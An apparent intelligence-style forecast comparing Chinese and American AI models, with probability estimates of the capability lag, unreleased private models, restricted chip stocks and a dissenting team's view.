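> On 1 September 2026 the best released Chinese model was 5.9 months behind the best American one on Epoch AI's index. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Better software or more attempts might produce a stronger result. On 1 June 2027 the best released Chinese model will probably (75 percent) be four to nine months behind on the same index, with a 15 percent chance of a longer lag and a 10 percent chance of a shorter one. If American companies block most distillation by February, the chance of a longer lag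 rises to 35 percent. At least one Chinese company almost certainly (93 percent) has a private model better than any it has released, and the chances are about even that such a model is more than three months ahead of the best released Chinese model. Chinese models may have dangerous skills that nobody has tested. China may hold about 330,000 restricted Nvidia chips. If they did nothing but run DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second each, they could run about 7 million copies at 50 tokens a second. Chips made in China would add to that ceiling. The agencies do not know how many copies are running. One team dissents. It believes that the lag already exceeds nine months, because the best Chinese model scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's revised index and the best American model scores 65. It will withdraw the dissent if a Chinese model comes within eight points of the American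 leader by 1 March. The agencies will score the lag forecast on 1 June 2027 and publish the result with the next estimate.
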